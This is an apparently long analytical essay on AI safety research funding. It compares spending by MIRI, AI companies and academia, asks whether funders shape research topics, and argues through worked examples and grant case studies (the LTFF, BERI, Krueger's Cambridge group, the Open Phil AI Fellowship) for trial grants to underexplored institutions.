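This estimate describes 2023, when McAleese first published it. Conjecture didn't exist in 2021, and the estimate assumes that Anthropic had 164 employees, about four times as many as in April 2022. Adding $32m to the non-profits' 2021 spending would therefore combine figures from two very different years.

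The doubling is also a rough compromise. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood's were 3.3 times. Using MIRI's ratio for the companies would lower the estimate to about $26m, while Redwood's would raise it to about $53m. (McAleese doesn't quite follow the rule for Anthropic, where a salary of $360,000 should give a cost of $720,000 a person instead of the $600,000 in the estimate.)

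The team sizes may also be too low. Multiplying Thomas and Eli's staff numbers for the four companies by McAleese's costs per person gives about $54m, the top of McAleese's range, even though their staff numbers were a year older.

McAleese thought the estimate was probably conservative because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than a non-profit does. A method that starts from salaries would greatly underestimate spending today, when Anthropic alone probably spends over $500m a year on computing for safety.

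For rough 2021 figures, I use the middle of McAleese's team sizes, which gives $5m for DeepMind and $7.5m for OpenAI. I halve Anthropic's $15m to $7.5m because the company had only just started. The table adds each group of organisations to those above it.

| Organisations included | Total | MIRI's share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six that disclosed their spending | $12.1m | 62% | 0.42 |
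| Plus CLR, at its planned $1.83m | $13.9m | 54% | 0.33 |
| Plus FHI, at a guessed $2.7m | $16.6m | 45% | 0.26 |
| Plus the three companies, at a guessed $20m | $36.6m | 20% | 0.16 |

The companies have 55% of the last total. With Thomas and Eli's higher staff numbers, they would have 74%, and the sum of squares would rise back to 0.22 because Anthropic and OpenAI would be much larger than the other organisations. MIRI's 62% is therefore mostly a result of which organisations published a budget. The companies were probably already paying for at least half the work in 2021, though nobody outside them could have confirmed it.

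### How much academia contributes

The comparison so far omits academics who work on related problems outside these groups. Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that their contribution was of at least the same order as the whole effective altruist effort.

The argument starts from the size of academia. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Some of their work on making AI more capable also makes existing systems safer, and some research on the safety of existing systems should help with more advanced ones. The relevant share of academic AI research is then:

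(C × a + S) × b

C is the share of research about capabilities, and a is the part of that research that also helps with present-day safety. S is the share directly about present-day safety, and b is the part of present-day safety research that will help people control much more advanced systems.

If, for illustration, C is 90%, a is 5%, S is 2% and b is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that related work was 80% less useful than work aimed directly at the problem, so these researchers would be equivalent to about 117 dedicated ones, which is a lot for a field of a few hundred people.

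The result is proportional to b, which is also the hardest number to know. If b is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 117 researchers to 12. If controlling advanced AI is a completely different problem from making today's systems reliable, b is close to zero and so is academia's contribution. Leech acknowledged this and had little confidence in the exact estimates.

Critics thought the 80% discount was too small. One commenter argued that the core problems need people deliberately trying to solve them, and guessed that effective altruists had done about 70% of the useful work. Another objected that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many zoologists. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, then named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were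 only examples that had come to mind.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because even the critic's guess leaves almost a third of the useful work to others.

McAleese's best estimate is that academia contributes only about $1m a year. This covers deliberate AI safety research by academics not funded by effective altruist donors. McAleese believed that donors such as Open Philanthropy funded most academic safety groups, so adding those groups' budgets would count the same money twice.

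For 2023, McAleese raised the figure to $11m by adding $10m from the National Science Foundation's programme. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that $10m, and leaving out its share would give $8.5m, which fits McAleese's definition better.

Leech estimated how much academic research is useful for AI safety, whatever its purpose, while McAleese estimated how much new money universities bring to research intended for it. Neither estimate includes CHAI or FHI, which both writers treat as part of the effective altruist effort. Taken alone, the $1m figure understates the role of universities, since CHAI and CSER together spent $2.55m in 2021.

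McAleese's definition is better for adding up funding. Leech's is more useful to a donor choosing a research topic, because some topics, such as robustness, will get a lot of academic attention whether or not the donor funds them.

Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety research over time and might eventually dwarf the effective altruist effort. This looks plausible from the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 31 papers from 2021 as AI safety, or 0.7%. It classified 999 papers, or 8.3%, as AI safety at the first two of the 2026 conferences.

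In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible connection to a well-known safety organisation or donor, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The other papers aren't a reliable measure of academic research, because the search misses some connections and many of the other authors may work for companies. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from people outside the organisations in the table.

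The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a far larger collection of papers for *Still a drop in the bucket*, which found that safety research jumped in 2023 but was still a tiny part of all AI research.

### Whether the payer shapes the topic

If companies choose different topics from universities and charities, the source of the money affects what gets studied as well as how much. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They searched the companies' websites, as well as preprints with safety-related terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They put each paper in whichever of 11 categories fit it best.

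Besides the 31 papers on human feedback, the count included 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on testing models for dangerous capabilities. These four subjects made up 86% of the total. There were no papers on interactions between AI systems or on AI control, which later became Redwood's main subject.

Delaney and colleagues expected three subjects to remain neglected because companies had little incentive to work on them: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and small models trained to behave badly so that researchers can study them. Commercial incentives explain the interpretability papers less well, since understanding how a model works doesn't obviously help to sell it.

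The review has no comparison group, so it can't show that companies neglect these subjects more than anyone else does. They may not, since the subjects are also rare in conference papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026, only 45, or 2%, were about interactions between AI systems. If the rate were also 2% among company papers, a sample of 80 would have roughly a one in five chance of containing none. Only 9 conference papers were about control, and 5 were about models trained to misbehave.

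Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared universities with companies in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at six American universities (including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability.

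Many papers have authors from several organisations, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, before adjustment | 795 | 383 |
| Safety and reliability papers, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
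| Safety and reliability share, adjusted | 12% | 17% |

The universities published more safety papers than the companies, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' published research. The companies worked mainly on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues were most worried about harms from products already in use. Papers on subjects such as misinformation, medical uses and persuasion made up only 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities', so commercial pressure can't be the main reason these subjects were neglected.

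Within that small group of papers, universities and companies differed in the topics they studied. Misinformation was the subject of 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers, while factual and coding errors were the subject of 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. This is roughly what you would expect if companies preferred problems whose solutions improve their products, though some of these percentages represent very few papers.

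The sample is also a poor match for the organisations in the first table. It leaves out independent institutes, Oxford and Cambridge. Berkeley is included, but a search for terms like "language model" would miss most of CHAI's theoretical work. Strauss and colleagues' definition of safety includes bias and privacy, which most counts of AI safety research exclude.

The lack of ethics research at companies may be due more to their staff than to their funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found shared concerns about transparency and weak governance, but 95.4% of the papers barely engaged with the other field or with the tensions between the two. If a company's founders come from the safety community, they will probably hire people they know and study the problems they already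 care about, even without commercial pressure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by field, not by funder, so they can't test this explanation. They also took the ethics papers from two academic conferences and many of the safety papers from research groups' websites. This difference in sources could by itself make the fields look further apart.

Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues can show that the source of funding causes the difference in topics. Researchers may choose an employer that already does the work they like. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI partly because he wanted to do more theory, so his choice of topic helped determine who paid him. Companies also have models that outsiders can't study, and they may keep some of their research secret. Donors often pick a group because they like its subject, as CLR's main funder probably did.

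A better test would follow the same researchers before and after their funding changed. A few people who left OpenAI allow this comparison, but the evidence is mixed. Olah kept studying the insides of neural networks when he moved to Anthropic, while Christiano's work became more theoretical at ARC.

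## Arguments for funding institutions that had received little

By the end of 2021, several of the best-known AI safety groups had more money than they could quickly spend, while many universities and small non-profits had received almost none for AI safety work. Some donors therefore looked for "underexplored" institutions, which might do good AI safety research but had received so little money for it that nobody really knew whether they could.

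There were four arguments for funding institutions that had received little. First, the established groups had little use for more money. Second, groups that depend on the same donors or ideas can fail together. Third, critics need funding from someone they aren't judging. Fourth, a small grant can help show whether an untried group is any good.

### Little use for more money

CHAI and MIRI each had enough money for at least five years, while GovAI, Redwood and ARC weren't asking for donations. If a group is short of good applicants rather than cash, another $100,000 mostly goes into its reserves. The same sum could pay for a year of research by someone who would otherwise have to stop. Unless that person's work is much worse than the group's, the money does more good funding that person.

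Some donors thought most charities need only about 18 months of reserves, because future donors can pay for future work and a charity that depends on them has more reason to show that it is doing well. That rule suits a charity that can raise money every December, but a university centre needs longer commitments because it has to promise doctoral students several years of support.

A group may also be short of money because its work is weaker. Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, often hesitated to fund doctoral students for this reason. He explained in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) that governments, universities and supervisors already paid for most of the good ones, so the applicants he saw were disproportionately people whom other funders had rejected.

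When other funders choose first, the share of strong students among those still looking for funding can fall sharply. Suppose 100 students look for funding and 30 of them are strong. If other funders accept 80% of the strong students and 30% of the weak ones, 6 strong and 49 weak students are left, so the share who are strong falls from 30% to 11%.

A donor can reduce this problem by finding out why an applicant has no money. The LTFF gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain because Brexit had made him ineligible for most of the usual funding. He had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge. The rules excluded him regardless of his ability, so his lack of funding was hardly evidence against him. A laboratory that lacks money because it opened after the year's deadlines may be as good as a well-funded one, but a group that every funder has turned down for three years is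 probably a worse choice.

### Groups that fail together

A donor who supports ten groups has not spread the money well if all ten rely on the same larger donor or the same theory of how AI will develop. The collapse of FTX hurt many groups at once, and a mistaken theory could do the same.

A somewhat weaker research group can be worth funding because it is different from the others. Suppose two groups each have a 50% chance of finding a way to control advanced AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if their chances are independent, but only 50% if both rely on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together. Two independent groups with a 35% chance each would have a 58% chance of at least one success.

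Delaney and colleagues made a similar argument about companies. They suggested that other funders might ideally support different research than companies do. Because it is hard to predict which research will work, they thought these funders should often support projects that will probably fail, if success would matter enough. They also thought universities might be especially suited to interpretability, which doesn't require the largest models. But companies already publish a lot on interpretability, so funding universities to study it would diversify the researchers more than the subject.

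The main drawback of spreading money out is that researchers who work apart can help each other less. Gleave thought it was hard to do good research in isolation and set a fairly high bar for funding anyone to try it for long. He supported $60,000 for Adam Shimi to work independently for a year, partly because Evan Hubinger of MIRI was advising Shimi for about an hour a week. Hubinger was also an LTFF manager and took no part in the vote. An hour of advice a week costs much less than an office in Berkeley, and it lets a researcher work outside the main centres without being cut off from them.

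Gleave also preferred 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to 11 who each produce 1 unit, though the total is the same. People in a larger group have to spend more time keeping up with each other, and a field's reputation depends partly on how good its average researcher is. This is a reason to give more support to people who are already productive before paying for new ones.

### The dispute over the Bay Area

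About 70% of the people in the 2022 staff estimates worked for organisations based in the San Francisco Bay Area. One critic, writing for donors at the end of 2021, thought this concentration was bad. The area is extremely expensive, and the critic considered it politically and socially dysfunctional. It also seemed to attract some very strange people and several cult-like groups, though this was apparently less true of the people doing useful work at AI organisations. Some funders also seemed to favour projects near them, as venture capitalists do. For these reasons, the critic mildly preferred projects elsewhere.

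A commenter replied that there was already some evidence about whether people did better work there. Donors could compare similar organisations in the Bay Area and Britain:

- OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind
- Open Philanthropy's research on the long-term future with FHI, CSER and the Global Priorities Institute
- CHAI with Oxford and DeepMind

Some people had worked on both sides, which would make the comparison more informative. The commenter added that the Bay Area had by far the best record in the world for producing technology companies and was among the top five regions for scientific research.

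The critic doubted that such a small and messy sample would reveal much. A donor can read CHAI's papers, so knowing its address adds very little. Location is more useful for judging things a donor can't observe, such as how a new organisation will turn out, but there is no data on those cases. The commenter agreed with most of this, but asked whether five years of results had changed the critic's expectations about new organisations.

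The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more data. DeepMind had Google's money, for example, and FHI's hiring freeze had nothing to do with whether Britain is a good place for research. The comparison also couldn't settle the argument about groups failing together, because a region can be the best place to work and still expose everyone there to the same donors and intellectual fashions. A mild preference for groups in other places seems reasonable when two groups look about equally good, but a donor shouldn't choose a clearly weaker group because of its location.

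### Who pays the critics

Donors and governments need people who will tell them when a well-known group's research is bad or a company's model is unsafe. Anyone who depends on that group's main donor, or on the company, has a reason to keep quiet. In 2021 almost everyone who could have assessed Open Philanthropy's grants had such a reason. Critics therefore need at least some of their money from other sources.

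But a second donor may be less independent than it looks. Six people recommended grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) first round of 2021, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The round's recommendations included $675,000 for the LTFF, according to the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Few people knew the field well enough to advise on grants, and most of them worked in it, so the overlap isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Still, a critic of the LTFF might not have felt much freer to criticize it when funded by SFF.

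Every critic depends on someone, but critics don't need complete independence. Around 2024, many groups that Good Ventures supported got about 80% of their money from it. Such a group would probably have to close if it lost that support, while a group that got 40% could make cuts and carry on. Having donors with different interests also helps, because a critic is then less likely to offend all of them at once.

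### Coefficient Giving's appeal to other donors

Coefficient Giving, which advises the largest donor, Good Ventures, has asked for more funders. In October 2025 it wrote that it could typically point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants Good Ventures would make with a little more money.

One reason to fund these institutions is that the source of a policy group's money affects how people see it. A right-of-centre group benefits from visibly right-of-centre donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

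This limit works like a matching offer. If a group accepts no more from Good Ventures than from all other donors combined, and it has raised $400,000 from them, Good Ventures can give it up to $400,000. Each additional dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give about one more.

However, Good Ventures would otherwise have given its matching dollar to someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a group does work worth 2 for every dollar, while Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1. A new donor's dollar then adds 2, and the matching dollar adds 1, because it buys work worth 2 instead of 1. The total gain is 3, which is within the range that Coefficient Giving claims. If the group were only as good as the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

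The claim is therefore plausible, but Coefficient Giving didn't publish a calculation to support it. It also advises donors and would like to advise more, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Its admission of blind spots is more convincing because it is less flattering.

Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but not its dependence on Coefficient Giving's judgement. However, Coefficient Giving also refers donors to two funds that make their own decisions, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It asks to hear from people who can give at least $250,000 a year. Smaller donors can help by finding and supporting new groups that are too small for a large grantmaker to notice, then referring them to larger grantmakers.

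### What a small grant can reveal

A donor can't know in advance how good an untried group is, but can learn something by giving it a small grant. The donor can then give much more if the group does well, or stop if it does badly, so the small grant is worth more than the research it pays for.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much difference this can make. A donor has $5m. An established group produces 1 unit of useful research for every $1m. A new group has a 20% chance of being very good, in which case it produces 3 units per $1m, but otherwise it produces only 0.3. On average, $1m for the new group produces:

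0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.84 units

That is less than the established group would produce, so a donor who had to choose one group and stick with it should give the established group the whole $5m, which would produce 5 units.

Suppose the donor instead gives the new group $1m, sees how it does, and then decides where to put the other $4m. If the new group is very good, the $4m produces 12 units there. If not, the donor gives the $4m to the established group, which produces 4. The expected total is:

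0.84 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.44 units

This is 29% more than 5 units, even though the trial itself loses the donor 0.16 units on average. All of the gain comes from being able to give more to a very good group.

The new group needs only about a 6.5% chance of success for the expected total to exceed 5, since that total is 4.3 + 10.7p, where p is the group's chance of success. At 6.5%, roughly 14 out of 15 new groups would fail, and a donor who tried only two or three would probably see only failures.

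The first argument also makes trials more attractive. If the established group already has plenty of money and would produce only 0.8 units with another $1m, the new group is the better choice even if the donor learns nothing from the trial.

### When a trial isn't worth it

The example assumes that the donor learns exactly how good the group is. In practice, a good group may have an unlucky year, and a weak one may write an impressive paper. Suppose the trial's result is correct only some of the time, equally often for good and bad groups, and the donor gives the new group the remaining $4m only if the result is favourable.

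| Trial gives the right verdict | Chance the group is very good after a favourable verdict | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% | 6.44 units |
| 80% | 50% | 5.67 |
| 70% | 37% | 5.29 |
| 60% | 27% | 4.90 |

The trial breaks even when its verdict is right 62.5% of the time. At 60%, the donor would have done better to give everything to the established group. The break-even rate is only slightly better than a coin toss, but early results in AI safety research may not be much more reliable.

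Evaluation also costs money. If the verdict is always right, the donor can spend up to about $1.03m of the remaining $4m on evaluation before the gain disappears. If it is right 80% of the time, the limit is about $556,000. The limit shrinks with the donor's budget, but evaluating a small grant can take nearly as long as evaluating a large one. For someone with $250,000 who starts with a $50,000 trial, the limit at 80% accuracy is about $28,000, which a few months of an expert's time could easily use up.

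A good group may also be unable to grow. If the new group can make good use of only another $1m and the established group gets the remaining $3m, the expected total falls from 6.44 to 5.24 units. This could easily happen at a university, because one professor can't suddenly supervise four times as many students.

Averaging evaluators' scores can rule out projects that have a small chance of doing very well, because a project that excites only one of six evaluators will usually be rejected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its procedure to avoid this. Each recommender estimated how much good further money would do at each applicant, and the funders decided how far to rely on each recommender. The procedure generally favoured projects that at least one person was excited about. This suits untried groups, but it also gives more influence to one person's misplaced enthusiasm.

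### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals

The LTFF came closest to making many small trials. Its May 2021 report covers 27 grants worth $1.65m, an average of about $61,000. Its *July 2021* report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists another 18, worth $982,469.

Some of the recipients were already known. John Wentworth, for example, got $35,000 to test the idea that different minds tend to form the same basic concepts. If the idea is right, people could more easily understand an AI system's thinking. He had already done a lot of work that the fund's managers admired, and four of the six gave his application the highest possible score.

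Other grants gave researchers more time to work. An Oxford doctoral student with a stipend of £15,000 a year got $41,869 for things like home office equipment, quick meals and a cleaner. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would let someone in this position do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of about $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior researcher's time, but would lean against paying $200.

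It is hard to know what would have happened without the money. Gleave thought the fund's grants for doctorates had mostly helped people start sooner rather than changed their careers, because talented students usually find funding somewhere. Nuño Sempere followed up on the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019 and seems to have found fairly encouraging results.

The LTFF did less well at sharing what it learned. Bergal and colleagues admitted that their July report was "substantially delayed". If only the fund's managers know which trials worked, larger donors can't follow up on them, and most of the gain in the worked example is lost.

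### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) focused on helping university groups after SFF took over its grantmaking in 2019. Open Philanthropy supported BERI's work with CHAI because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

BERI spent $2.3m in 2021, almost twice as much as CHAI. It had five main partners, including CHAI, FHI and CSER, and was trying out ten others. Some of these were at famous universities such as MIT and Princeton, but one was at Teesside in the north of England, which few AI safety donors would have found by themselves.

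In the first half of 2021, SFF's recommenders proposed $879,000 for BERI's work with FHI, CSER and a group at Stanford. More than half of that was for BERI's work with FHI, which could hardly hire anyone itself at the time.

BERI chooses which groups to help but rarely turns down their requests. Donors therefore have to trust its choice of groups and can't expect it to stop a weak project.

BERI also asked the groups what difference its help had made. BERI says they reported that 35% of the projects it helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone ahead, but more slowly or with more effort. They also said that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or harder. That figure comes from a single respondent who answered 20%, which suggests that only about 20 people responded.

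These results are good, but people who get free help have a reason to praise it. The calculation also gives every group the same weight, however many projects it had. Even so, BERI probably saved researchers a lot of time, since most of the reported benefit was in speed and effort, which they were well placed to judge. They would find it much harder to know whether a project would have happened without BERI.

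### David Krueger's group at Cambridge

David Krueger was starting a research group at Cambridge in 2021 when SFF's recommenders proposed $1m for it. The LTFF gave $200,000, on the understanding that it would get back the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to Krueger. If both funds kept to this, the group received about $1.08m in total rather than $1.2m.

Gleave supported the LTFF grant mainly because he thought it would help train and recruit researchers. He thought CHAI was the only university group with a critical mass of researchers on technical AI safety, and that many students who cared about the subject therefore ended up working on something else. He estimated that students from a specialised group would save six months to a year of reading and thinking after they graduated. A group at Cambridge could also recruit people from outside the effective altruism movement, which had influenced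 a large share of the field.

The money was also meant to fix some immediate problems. Krueger had accepted the job too late for his new students to apply for most funding that year. The laboratory he was joining had only about two graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) per student.

Gleave didn't want to fund university groups indiscriminately. He thought that most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so universities, and that applicants from elsewhere would be significantly weaker. He may well be right, but this leaves very few untried institutions to fund. Krueger's group was new, but it was at one of the most famous universities in the world, and Krueger had already helped write several research agendas on AI safety.

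The number of papers wouldn't be enough to judge these grants. A donor would need to know who joined the group, whether they had already planned to work on AI safety, and what they did afterwards.

### Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which paid for doctoral students interested in the long-term effects of AI, was very selective from the beginning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) announced seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants. The next class had more than 175 applicants (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019), and the one after that had more than 380 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, 2020). In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose only 4 of 397 applicants. The class grew to 11 fellows in 2022 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, 2022).

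| Class | Fellows | Promised over five years | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.245m | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.325m | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3m | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1m | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.84m | $167,000 |
| Total | 40 | $8.71m | $218,000 |

Open Philanthropy promised about $3.6m to the 15 students chosen as fellows in 2018 and 2019. A reviewer who checked the abstracts on the fellows' websites found that over half had no AI safety publications from 2019 to 2021. Only two had helped write a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant.

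Open Philanthropy replied that it hadn't meant the fellowship to be only for AI safety and had partly aimed to build a community. But fellows in the first two classes showed little sign of working together. A quick look at abstracts is a crude test, and some of the students had probably not finished their doctorates and could still have moved into the field later. Still, the result suggests that funding people because they are interested in AI safety is a slow and uncertain way to get research on it.

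The terms of the fellowship also made its effect harder to measure. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered up to five years of support, including a $40,000 annual stipend, and invited applications from students who already had funding. For those students, the money would have paid for research that would probably have happened anyway.

### Programmes for new institutions in 2025 and 2026

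Large donors have since taken over some of the work that was once done mostly by small funds. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025, compared with 28 AI grants from Open Philanthropy in 2021. It also funds people who want to move into the field and aims to decide on their applications within six weeks.

Some of the money has gone to newer university programmes. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* reproduces the record of two grants, totalling $380,800, to the University of Chicago and BERI. They paid for a summer programme in which students do their own research on AI and other existential risks. Open Philanthropy had first supported the laboratory in June 2024, so it was following up an earlier grant, in line with the argument for trials.

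Much smaller grants have supported work at established institutions. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab* records $59,400 for a Berkeley laboratory that studies how AI systems can work with and around people. In May 2025, BERI received $56,915 for a workshop on technical AI governance at a machine learning conference in Vancouver, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* (2025). A workshop can introduce researchers to the field cheaply, but it gives little evidence of how well any one institution would handle longer projects.

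Several other funders now look for new groups or academics:

- SFF makes quick "speculation grants", typically of up to $400,000. Anyone who applies for one is also considered for its next main round.
- BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It had given about $400,000 and planned to give ten times as much.
- Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, started a $10m programme for foundational research on AI safety.

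Groups outside the United States are harder to fund. By about 2024, probably more than 20 think tanks in other countries were avoiding Good Ventures' money, and some Chinese projects could accept donations only from Chinese citizens. A larger budget at Coefficient Giving would do little for these groups, so they need donors from their own countries.

Some of the young organisations that Coefficient Giving has funded have succeeded. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, produces data on AI progress that governments and newspapers now use. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples to attract other donors, and its list leaves out grants that failed. Estimating the chance of success in the worked example would require counting those as well.
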